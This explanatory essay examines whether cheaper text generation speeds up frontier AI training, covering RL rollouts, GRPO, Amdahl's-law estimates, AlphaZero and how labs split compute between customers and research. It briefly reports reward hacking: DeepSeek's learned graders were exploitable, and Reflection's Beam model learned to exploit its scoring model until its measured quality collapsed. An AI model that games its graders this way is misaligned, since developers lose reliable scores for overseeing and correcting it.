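# Does cheaper inference speed up frontier AI training? Reinforcement-learning rollouts and synthetic data

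## How text generation became part of training

A large language model is a computer program that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training. Inference, or generation, means running the trained model to produce text, one token at a time. For several years, developers trained models on text that people had written and ran inference only afterwards, for customers. They now train models partly on text that models generate, so the cost of inference has become part of the cost of training.

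Pre-training, the first stage, uses fixed text. Developers collect web pages, code and scientific papers, split them into tokens and store them. At each step the model predicts every token in a batch of stored sequences from the tokens before it, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the actual tokens slightly more probable. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model this way on 23.8 trillion tokens. Its engineers prepared the sequences offline, so the training software only had to read them from storage (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The files do not depend on the state of the model, so a developer can prepare them once and use them for many runs.

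### Three routes for generated text

Synthetic data is the loosest link between text generation and training. A developer has an existing model write or rewrite text, such as problems with worked solutions, and adds the result to the data stored for a later training run. (Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.) The text can be generated anywhere and at any time. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, reported that at least one laboratory was producing synthetic data on chips that it had bought to serve customers at peak times and that otherwise stood idle. Developers now use synthetic data even in the early stages of training. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes a "mid-training" stage that mixes the best web text with traces of step-by-step reasoning, and he is unsure whether any base models without such traces in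 their training data still exist.

In rejection sampling, a model generates many answers to each question, a check picks out the good ones, and the developer trains on those in the ordinary way. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek did a round of this between two stages of reinforcement learning when it built its R1 model. Rejected answers cost as much to generate as accepted ones. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, the developer has to generate twenty answers, on average, to get one training example.

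Reinforcement learning (RL) also uses the failed attempts, and it ties generation to learning most closely. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the optimiser changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The changed model then attempts more tasks. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that RL, unlike pre-training, requires developers to keep generating new attempts rather than simply reuse old ones, because every update changes the model.

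### One step of reinforcement learning

A training step begins with a batch of tasks, such as maths problems with known answers or software bugs to fix. The generator, the group of chips that runs inference, produces several rollouts for each task. A rollout is one complete attempt; if the task involves tools, it alternates between the model's actions and the tools' output. Attempts at the same task differ because the software draws each token at random from the model's predicted probabilities. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, used 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts each. A rollout could run to 32,768 tokens, a limit DeepSeek later doubled. At 512 rollouts per step, the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts.

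Scoring comes next. For maths, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests. Where no program can decide, developers use a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) or have another language model grade the attempt. DeepSeek's researchers kept learned graders out of R1-Zero's training because they had found that such graders could be exploited in long runs. Scoring is often quick. A reward model processes a finished answer in a single pass, and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) treats the scoring time as negligible. But Gholipour and colleagues note that test suites and judge models can delay the whole step.

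The scores then have to become instructions for changing the weights. A raw score is a poor guide, since a pass on an easy task means little. Most methods therefore compute an advantage, which measures how much better an attempt did than the model usually does on that task. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1, estimates "usually" from the other rollouts in the same group. For rollout *i* with reward *rᵢ* in a group of *G*,

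$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread.

Take a group of eight rollouts in which two reach the right answer and score 1 while six fail and score 0. The mean is 0.25. By the formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), a group with *k* right answers has standard deviation √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, here √12/8, or about 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. The same calculation for other groups of eight gives:

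| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in group |

A rare success therefore changes the model's weights a lot, as does a rare failure. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra emphasis to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and some researchers drop this step. Dropping it weakens the signal from hard questions on which a single attempt succeeded, and those may be the ones most worth learning from.

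The trainer, a second group of chips, then updates the weights. It raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in rollouts with negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token in a rollout, even when the rollout is 30,000 tokens long. It also clips the update to stop a single batch from changing the model too much.

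Finally, the trainer sends the new weights to the generator. Reflection's generating machines copied the weights directly from the trainer's memory and relayed them to one another, pausing only to load and verify them. In the simplest setup, each stage waits for the previous one to finish. Large runs overlap the stages and accept some policy staleness, which means the trainer learns from rollouts generated with slightly older weights.

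In the first and last rows of the table, where all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, the developer pays for eight full rollouts from which the model learns nothing. Every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction and the standard deviation are both zero. Implementations avoid dividing by zero by setting the advantages to zero, and a short proof in *ExTra* (2026) confirms that the reward then contributes nothing to the update.

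Groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails are common when tasks are too easy or too hard for the model. With eight rollouts per group, a model that solves a task 95% of the time will succeed on all eight in about 66% of groups. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1% of groups have uniform results. Increasing the group size to 64 lowers the share of uniform groups on the 95% task to about 4%, so cheaper generation would directly add some learning signal, but extra rollouts add none on a task that the model never solves.

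### Why generation uses chips poorly

A chip must load numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them, and generating text requires a lot of loading for very little arithmetic. The model has to generate tokens one at a time because each depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory again and use each weight only once. It must also read the key-value (KV) cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to reprocess them.

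Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates how much of an Nvidia H100 chip's arithmetic capacity is used in generating text. Generating one token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, and each weight usually occupies two bytes, so the chip performs roughly one operation for every byte it reads. It could perform about 295 in the time it takes to read that byte. An H100 generating a single sequence therefore leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity idle, and better arithmetic software can't change that.

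The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip generates many sequences at once and reads the weights once for all of them. Around 295 sequences would be enough to keep the arithmetic units fully used, but the KV cache limits the benefit because each sequence has its own. Doubling the batch doubles the cache to read, and for long texts the cache becomes larger than the weights. In Llama-3-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, one sequence of 128,000 tokens needs 42 gigabytes of cache, about half the memory of an H100.

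*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates how fast an older Meta model with 13 billion weights could generate text on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, using sequences of 8,192 tokens. In theory, the system generates about 200 tokens per second for one sequence and 788 for a batch of sixteen, beyond which it runs out of memory. Even with room for 240 sequences, it would reach only 964. With a cache one-fifth the size, a batch of 64 fits and throughput rises to about 3,750 tokens per second. Gains like this, which come from changing the model's design and require no new hardware, are a large part of what "cheaper inference" means in practice.

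A training pass avoids most of the memory-traffic problem because the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once and use each weight it reads on all of them. This holds for pre-training and for the trainer in RL, which receives rollouts only after the generator has finished them. Training on a token takes more arithmetic than generating it, around six operations per weight against two, because the error signal also has to pass backwards through the model. On arithmetic alone, generation would be the smaller part of RL. But memory traffic slows generation, so it takes up a larger share of an RL run's chip time than of its operations, and it can take more chip time than training. Parallel passes are also inefficient in some ways, and Reflection's pre-training achieved only 21% of its chips' peak arithmetic rate.

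Rollouts can be generated in larger batches than customer requests because nobody is waiting for an individual rollout. People who use a chatbot or a coding agent want a quick reply, and Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* treats serving as a trade-off between speed and cost per token. A rollout generator can fill its batches as far as memory allows. But rollouts differ enormously in length. As the short ones finish, the batch empties, and the last few long ones run almost alone, leaving the arithmetic units mostly idle. In one RL workload profiled in *Beat the long tail* (2025), the number of sequences running at once fell sharply after roughly the first hundred tokens. If the trainer needs the complete batch, it has to wait for the longest rollouts to finish.

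### From human feedback to reasoning models

Text generation became part of training well-known language models through human feedback. In March 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, which trained a language model on demonstrations written by people, trained a reward model on people's comparisons between answers, and then used RL to raise the language model's scores from the reward model. Lambert treats this recipe as canonical. The language model was already generating some of its own training material, which the reward model scored by predicted human preference.

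With o1 in 2024, OpenAI changed the purpose of RL by using it on a large scale to teach the model to reason through long chains of intermediate steps. o1's results improved with more compute, both in training and on each answer. According to Patel and AJ, the largest gains came in fields where a program can check the result. Demand for generation rose because automatic checks removed the need for a human judgement behind every score, and because the answers became much longer.

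OpenAI kept the details to itself, but DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025. Its researchers started R1-Zero from a pre-trained model, used no human-written solutions, and scored rollouts only for correct answers and correct format. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The rollouts also grew steadily longer, though nobody had set out to lengthen them, so each training step needed more generation than the steps before.

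In June 2025 Patel and AJ wrote that "inference performance now directly impacts training speed", and reported that OpenAI had merged its research and applied-research inference teams as a result. They also judged that laboratories were still spending little on RL compared with pre-training, which has since changed. Reflection's RL run for Beam in 2026 produced more than 100 million rollouts in about four weeks, about twenty times R1-Zero's total. It used roughly 10,500 chips, with about four or five generating rollouts for each one training.

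### The question

If engineers halve the cost of generating a token, a developer can put the saving into training, with larger groups of rollouts, more tasks, longer rollouts or more synthetic text, or it can finish the planned run sooner. If this works, the strongest model in existence on some later date will be more capable than it would otherwise have been, so the capability frontier will have moved. The developer can instead run its existing model for less money, which may lower prices, increase use or improve margins but doesn't make the best model more capable. Cheaper tokens also allow an existing model to reason for longer about each question, which can improve its answers, but this is also a change in deployment because the model's weights stay the same.

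The same saving can contribute to both lower prices and faster training, so a drop in prices doesn't show whether training has sped up. An increase in the number of rollouts doesn't show this either. Gholipour and colleagues define rollout efficiency as the cost of reaching a given level of quality, and they point out that faster generation makes a rollout cheaper but no more useful for learning. The question is how much better the strongest model would be at a given date if generation cost less but the chips, tasks and researchers were the same.

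## The case that cheaper generation raises the frontier

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, argues that cheaper generation leads to more capable models. Its paper *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that performance rises log-linearly with the length of RL training. Each equal gain in score therefore requires multiplying the amount of training, so RL quickly gets expensive. The paper concludes that the training system's efficiency is critical because "it sets how much RL you can afford", and therefore how capable models can become. Inference is only one part of that system, but in the firm's test runs the trainer often stood idle waiting for rollouts.

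The Chinese developer MiniMax had made a similar argument about its own model a year earlier. In most language models, the computation needed for attention (the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones) grows with the square of the text's length. MiniMax used a less demanding form of attention in seven of every eight layers. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the model needs about a quarter of the arithmetic of DeepSeek's R1 to generate 100,000 tokens, which makes RL on long answers easier to scale. The full RL run took three weeks on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, at a rental cost of $534,700. MiniMax also credits a new training algorithm, which matched a rival's results in half the steps in a separate test, so it is unclear how much of the low cost is due to cheaper generation.

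In a comment that Willison (2025) quoted, the essayist Gwern wrote that much of the point of a model like o1 was to produce training data for the next model. If o1 reaches a correct answer after many dead ends, a developer can delete the dead ends and train the successor on the clean solution. Cheaper inference makes this training data cheaper to produce.

The forum post *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs* also argues that people label data slowly, whereas developers can easily scale up automated data generation. If models eventually made most human labelling unnecessary, post-training (everything after pre-training) could use much more compute. Patel and AJ apply the same reasoning to export controls, which they expect to leave Chinese developers with fewer rollouts.

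### The premises

The argument depends on four premises:

1. Generation is a large share of the cost of training.
2. Methods that make generation cheaper for customers also make it cheaper for training.
3. Developers can turn the freed compute into more or better training.
4. More or better training makes the strongest models more capable.

*SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts can take 70% of the compute in an RL run when answers reach 16,000 tokens. Gholipour and colleagues cite or measure shares from 49% to more than 90% of the time for a training step. For the larger of Xiaomi's two new models, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts rollouts at 43.8% of the cost of RL and grading at another 12.7%. Language-model agents did much of the grading, so cheaper inference could lower expenses that make up as much as 56.5% of that cost. None of these figures includes pre-training, so generation's share of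 a model's total training cost is smaller.

The evidence that savings in serving models to customers carry over to training comes mainly from engineering practice. *GLM-5* (2026) reports raising the throughput of its RL system with two techniques also used there: predicting several tokens at once, and separating the processing of prompts from the generation of new tokens. But a method that works for customers may need fixes before it works for training. At MiniMax, the generation and training software computed slightly different numbers, and the model's rewards didn't rise until engineers fixed the mismatch.

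The value of freed compute depends on the supply of tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that developers must build most RL tasks from scratch, often with a lot of human work. Reflection gathered several million tasks for its Beam model and kept nearly one million after filtering for quality and difficulty. A developer that has run out of suitable tasks gains little from cheaper rollouts.

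Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training. If they are right about the base model, this is good evidence that post-training can advance the frontier. It is weaker evidence that more compute raises capability, because OpenAI was also buying large amounts of new training data and tasks during those months. The Beam and MiMo-V2.6 runs support that claim more directly, since scores were still rising as the developers added RL compute. However, those models were behind the frontier.

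### How much faster training becomes

Even if all four premises hold, making generation ten times cheaper doesn't make training ten times cheaper. Let *f* be generation's share of the original cost and *s* the factor by which engineers speed it up. If the whole run used to cost 1, generation now costs *f*/*s*, while everything else still costs 1 − *f*. The speed-up of the whole run is therefore

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

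This is Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing. With the 70% share from SortedRL, making generation twice as fast cuts the run to 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65 of its original time, a speedup of 1.54 times. Making it ten times as fast cuts the run to 0.37 of its original time, a speedup of 2.7 times. The speedup can't exceed about 3.3 times, because the other 30% would remain even if generation took no time.

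| Generation's share of cost | Generation 2× faster | Generation 10× faster | Generation free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.21 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| 44% | 1.28 | 1.66 | 1.79 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

The 35% row would describe a developer that spends half its training compute on RL and 70% of that half on generation. Free generation would speed up this developer's overall training by about as much as doubling generation speed would speed up its RL stage.

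Engineers at Nvidia measured the effect on a model with 8 billion weights (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*). They used a small draft model to propose several tokens at a time, which the main model then checked together. This check rejects enough proposals to leave the main model's output probabilities unchanged. Before the change, generation took 65% to 72% of the time in each step. In one experiment, generation became 1.77 times faster and the whole step 1.41 times faster; in the other, the factors were 1.54 and 1.35. The formula predicts almost exactly these results.

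Iso and colleagues treat the speed of learning as throughput multiplied by effectiveness, the useful signal in each unit of work. By this measure, a method that doubles throughput but halves the value of each rollout doesn't speed up learning, which is why it matters that the probabilities stay the same. Accuracy on a maths competition followed nearly the same path with and without the draft model, so their method kept its gain.

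The formula needs care when generation and training run at the same time on separate chips, because the time for a step then depends mostly on the slower side. In a test with twelve machines generating and four training, Iso and colleagues found that the draft model shortened each step by a factor of only 1.24, because most of the generation already overlapped with training. To get the rest of the saving, a developer has to move chips from generating to training, so *f* is better measured as a share of chip time than as a share of elapsed time.

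A developer can take the gain in different forms. Imagine an RL run that costs $10 million and lasts 100 days, with 70% of both going on generation. If generation becomes twice as fast, the developer can:

- finish the same run in 65 days;
- spend $6.5 million on it instead of $10 million;
- keep the original budget and train on 1.54 times as many rollouts.

Only the extra rollouts directly make the finished model more capable. A shorter run produces the same model sooner, which raises the frontier only if that model is the strongest available or the developer uses the time saved to start the next one. The developer may spend the money saved on research, or on something unrelated to training.

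The developer could also keep the number of training updates the same and spend the whole saving on generation. Its $7 million generation budget would then buy twice as many rollouts, and it could train on the more informative half. If generation were ten times cheaper, it would have ten times as many rollouts to choose from. The ceiling of 3.3 limits how many rollouts a developer can afford to train on, but selecting among rollouts lets it benefit from cheaper generation beyond that point. The benefit depends on how much better the selected rollouts are.

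If Amodei's log-linear pattern holds, these factors would raise scores modestly. Training 1.54 times as much is about 0.6 of a doubling, and 2.7 times as much is about 1.4 doublings. Free generation would add about 1.7 doublings of RL compute. Gains of this size could still determine which of two closely matched developers has the stronger model.

### AlphaZero as a precedent

Developers used most of a training system's chips for generation before they did so with language models. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without any human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program started with random weights, was given only the rules, and learned by playing against itself.

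To choose a move, AlphaZero searched through many simulated continuations, guided by a neural network that estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the result, which the rules determined, and to match the probabilities the search had given each move. Searching ahead generally finds better moves than the network's first guess, so the network was learning from stronger play than its own. The updated network then played the next games, starting each search from a better first guess.

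To train AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPU chips to generate games and only 64 second-generation chips to train the network. The chips aren't equivalent, so the 78 to 1 ratio isn't the ratio of costs. Generation needed so many chips because the program had to evaluate many positions to choose one move, while training needed only the position and the outcome of the search. The 64 training chips still processed 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version then played Stockfish 100 times without losing.

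Nine years later, the *Beam Model Technical Report* described a far less lopsided split, with four or five generating chips for each training chip. AlphaZero shows that a system can turn huge amounts of generation into capability far beyond its starting point, but it had advantages that a language model usually lacks. The rules scored every game correctly and at almost no cost. The program never ran out of tasks, because each game was new, and its opponent improved exactly as fast as it did. Maths problems with known answers and code with good tests come fairly close to these conditions. Most professional work doesn't, because nobody has a cheap and reliable way to score it.

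### When the feedback loop compounds

Gwern argues that language models can be trained in a loop like AlphaZero's, with rejection sampling in place of self-play. Each new model can reach the same answers with less effort than the last, which leaves more of the generation budget for harder problems. Reflection used part of this loop for Beam. It generated solutions with an earlier version of the model, filtered them for correctness and quality, and used the remaining solutions as starting data for one of Beam's two specialist models. After RL, both specialists helped train the final model.

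Better models can also improve other parts of the process. Patel and AJ point out that a model that reasons better is also a better judge of answers that no program can check. Reflection used AI agents to turn changes in public software projects into training tasks with tests. Cheaper generation therefore lets labs afford better grading and more tasks, as well as more attempts. Xiaomi describes its RL work as a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which models keep extending their own capabilities. However, its results come from individual training runs and don't show that one generation of models speeds up the next.

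Repeated rounds of generating and training don't necessarily compound, and the value of extra rounds depends on whether the gains from each one hold up. Suppose the first round adds one point and each later round yields *k* times the gain of the round before. If *k* is 0.5, three rounds add 1.75 points and six add 1.97, so a developer that used cheaper generation to run six rounds instead of three would gain only 12.5% more. If *k* is 1, twice as many rounds bring twice the gain. If *k* is 1.2, three rounds add 3.6 points and six add 9.9. These values are illustrative, and nobody has published a measurement of *k* for a frontier developer.

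They hold up only if the developer keeps finding tasks of the right difficulty. As a model improves, more of its training tasks become too easy to teach it anything. Reflection introduced a harder set of software tasks 83% of the way through Beam's RL run. Practice in subjects that are easy to check can also improve a model in others, which makes it less urgent to build tasks for every skill. Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 over a stretch of the run that contained no search or browsing tasks.

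The checks also have to stay reliable as the model gets better at satisfying them, or extra generation gives it more chances to find and exploit their flaws. Reflection ran into this when it trained Beam to hold better conversations, with another model scoring the answers. In the first version of the training, Beam's measured quality peaked early and then collapsed as it learned to exploit the scoring model. The second version stopped improving early. The third, with stronger judges and fixes for the exploits, improved throughout. To keep the scores in line with what people preferred, Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks on answers to 200 to 300 prompts, a step that cheaper generation doesn't speed up.

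## The case that cheaper generation mainly changes deployment

The opposing view is that most of the saving from cheaper generation goes into running existing models. RL may improve models mainly by teaching them to make use of longer answers, in which case the extra length adds to the cost of every use. The developer can also use the freed chips to serve paying customers. If customers respond to cheaper tokens by using more of them, there may be no freed chips at all.

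### Paying for capability at every use

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the argument about longer answers in the most detail. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, he suggested that the era of progress mainly through scaling up pre-training was ending. In October 2025 he tried to work out how much reasoning models had gained from RL. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the late-2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, and estimated what the newer model would score with only as many tokens as the older one. He credited the improvement at equal token use to RL itself and the rest to longer reasoning. The gains below are in percentage points.

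| Test | Gain at the old answer length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition maths) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These results cover one pair of models, and Ord had to assume that the newer Sonnet was built from the older one. The shares also depend on what counts as a gain from training. On MATH, the newer model reasoned for up to thirty times as long, and Ord says RL taught it to do so productively. Without that training, most of the gain in the third column would probably disappear too, so the table is a better guide to who pays for the improvement than to what caused it.

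Ord's economic argument depends on who pays. By his rough estimate, RL added about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, while answers thirty times as long cost thirty times as much. A developer pays for training once and can recover the money by finding more customers or selling the model for longer. But the total cost of long answers rises with the number of customers, the time the model is on sale and how heavily each customer uses it, so the developer can recover that cost only if customers are willing to pay more for each query.

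Ord doubts that most of them will. A $20 monthly subscription is less than a dollar a day, and he thinks the limit for most people is around $10 a day. Businesses might pay much more for some work, such as coding, though he is sceptical of that too. Once consumers reach their limit, their answers can get longer only as fast as tokens get cheaper.

In this picture, cheaper generation is very valuable because it makes long answers affordable. Ord also estimates, from data that Epoch AI considers thin, that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more RL. At that rate, multiplying RL by some factor helps as much as multiplying answer length by the square root of that factor. If generation makes up 70% of the cost of RL, making it ten times cheaper lets a developer do 2.7 times as much RL for the same money, which helps as much as making answers about 1.6 times as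 long. At deployment, the same price cut lets the developer generate answers ten times as long for the same money.

In its reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI agrees that RL's gains come largely from longer outputs. But it expects the cost burden on users to be temporary, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. Costs fall because chips and inference software improve, smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, and developers train models to reason more concisely. At the fast end of that range, a job that costs $50,000 with the first model able to do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

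Epoch AI's worked example comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

The two figures imply that the price per token nearly tripled, so the saving came entirely from a better model that needed fewer tokens. Falling costs at a fixed level of capability are partly a result of progress in training, so they can't by themselves show that cheap generation drives that progress.

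Epoch AI also cautions that models below a certain size may be too small to work well as general agents, however developers train them. It adds that distilled models tend to be brittle and to do unusually well on benchmarks, so a trend measured on benchmarks may exaggerate the fall in cost. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gives a far higher figure. According to 龙's *SemiAnalysis创始人*, a Chinese account of an interview with him, his firm's daily tests of chips and software on current models show the cost of inference at equal quality falling about 60-fold a year.

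Either rate would weaken Ord's claim that the burden persists. But both are consistent with the broader view that the savings go to deployment, because making last year's best performance cheaper doesn't improve on this year's best.

### Customers and researchers compete for chips

Serving customers has become very profitable. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, recorded in August 2026, Patel said a megawatt of compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year, and that Anthropic's annual revenue per megawatt had gone as high as $50 million. The company's accounts point to a similar ratio. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) put its revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, and Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026)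 reported that serving customers took less than a third of the compute bill. Each dollar of compute spent on customers therefore brought in more than five dollars of revenue.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why investors would let a company give up that revenue. Suppose a lab has 20 gigawatts and could earn $100 billion a year from each. If it moves another 10% of its capacity from customers to training, it gives up $200 billion a year. This assumes the lab could sell the tokens that capacity would produce at current prices, which gets harder as it sells more.

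How many chips an efficiency gain frees depends on how customers react. Take a lab with 100 chips, 40 of them serving customers. Its engineers double the number of tokens that each chip can generate, and the lab goes on meeting all of its customers' demand:

| Customers' use of tokens | Chips serving customers | Chips left for research and training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 | 80 |
| 1.5 times as high | 30 | 70 |
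| 2 times as high | 40 | 60 |
| 3 times as high | 60 | 40 |

If more efficient generation causes use to triple, research and training lose a third of their chips. Each remaining chip can generate more rollouts than before, but experiments that involve little generation have less hardware.

Dylan Patel expects labs to limit how much customer demand they meet. He says labs now use about 50% of their compute for research, 10% for developing the models they release, and 40% for serving customers. He thinks the share for customers will keep shrinking, a prediction he calls "very non-consensus". As each megawatt earns more, a lab could pay out the extra profit as dividends, but Patel thinks executives and boards would rather build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most human intellectual work, because they expect it to be worth far more. In his account, labs serve customers on such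 a scale mainly to pay for a larger training fleet.

He says the shift has already begun. Anthropic keeps adding more compute each month, but by the summer it was no longer adding revenue at an increasing rate, so he infers that a growing part of the new capacity was going to research and development (R&D). The slowdown may have another cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter to a temporary decline in the quality of its models relative to its rivals'. A lab might well give chips to its researchers because customers don't want them, and take them back when demand recovers.

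The accounts are better evidence for Patel's view. Epoch AI worked out from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Customers' share was therefore about 40%, compared with less than a third in the first half of 2026. The two figures come from different kinds of source, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, Anthropic was using most of its compute for R&D when serving customers was already very profitable. Mowshowitz also interprets its filing to mean that the core business plan is to "close the loop", with AI helping to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

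There is also a reason for labs to want more research chips as their models improve. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and compute is wasted without good ideas to test. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{R\&D compute}^{0.45}$$

where labour includes work done by AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, each extra chip in R&D becomes more valuable too, so the lab has a strong incentive to add chips. The exponents also show how limited the benefit can be. In the first row of the table above, R&D gets 80 chips instead of 60, an increase of a third. With the same labour, progress would be about 14% faster.

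Most of those chips wouldn't go into training the strongest model. Patel says that pre-training Anthropic's Mythos model took less than 200 megawatts for about two months, and that the RL stage never used more than that at one time, while the company had gigawatts in total. The rest of the R&D capacity mostly ran experiments on new architectures, data and training methods. He adds that generating more rollouts doesn't necessarily make RL work better. Chips that a lab moves from serving customers to R&D may therefore improve frontier models mainly through better ideas, and more slowly than a larger training run would.

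Regulation could push chips back towards customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies publish audited figures on how they use their compute and shift much of it from capabilities research to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They assume that serving customers advances the frontier much less than R&D does. But a cap on chips wouldn't limit how much each chip produces, so cheaper generation would become one of the few ways left to do more RL.

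### Longer answers and larger tasks

Total spending can rise even when each task gets cheaper, as Patel has seen at his own firm, SemiAnalysis. 张's *SemiAnalysis最新访谈* reports, from another interview, that Patel said a task that took an older model 100,000 tokens and ten exchanges might take a newer one 25,000 tokens and a single exchange. Yet whenever Anthropic released a better version of its Opus model, the firm's spending fell for about a week and then shot up, because staff found they could do things that had been impossible before. The firm of about 90 people was spending less than $100,000 a year on AI in November 2025. By the time of the interview, its annual rate was $11 million.

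This is one unusually keen customer, and much of the growth came from staff using coding agents for the first time. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* saw a similar pattern across Anthropic's customers, with more agents completing more steps and using more tokens per task. Patel thinks models make new work possible faster than the industry can add computing capacity, so he expects chips to stay scarce. If he is right, customer demand will keep competing with training for the chips that efficiency gains free up.

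But a longer answer isn't always worse value compared with hiring a person. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why inference bills grow. Models take on larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, and they may use more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose a model costs $5 to run on a job for which a person would charge $100. If it later costs $50 on a $1,000 job, the bill has grown tenfold but is still 5% of the person's price. If it costs $300 on that job, the share has risen to 30%, and it can't keep rising like that for long before the person is cheaper.

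Ord's worry about willingness to pay is strongest for the second kind of growth. A company that hands a week's work to a model can pay for a week's worth of tokens. The first kind also has more to do with capability than the price of tokens. SemiAnalysis's bills jumped after a better model arrived, so its experience is only weak evidence that a price cut alone would have had the same effect.

### When longer use sets the frontier

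The case so far treats longer answers as a matter of deployment because the model's weights stay the same. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models for which this separation between training and deployment doesn't hold. Some models now keep getting better results when they spend far more compute on a task than they spent on almost any task in training, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation.

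To measure it, he first needs a figure for the compute per task in training. The single largest task would be a poor choice, since a model learns little from one outlier. He therefore takes the amount *N* such that 99% of all training compute went to tasks using no more than *N* each. If performance still rises at ten or a thousand times *N*, the model is extrapolating. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which improvement stops. The slope compares the actual gain beyond *N* with the gain that the earlier trend would predict:

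$$p = \frac{\text{score at } C - f(N)}{f(C) - f(N)}$$

Here *C* is an amount of compute greater than *N*, and *f* is a curve fitted to the model's scores below *N*. Say a model scores 50 at *N* and had been gaining ten points with each tenfold increase in compute. The trend predicts 70 at 100 times *N*. If it actually scores 60, its slope is 0.5.

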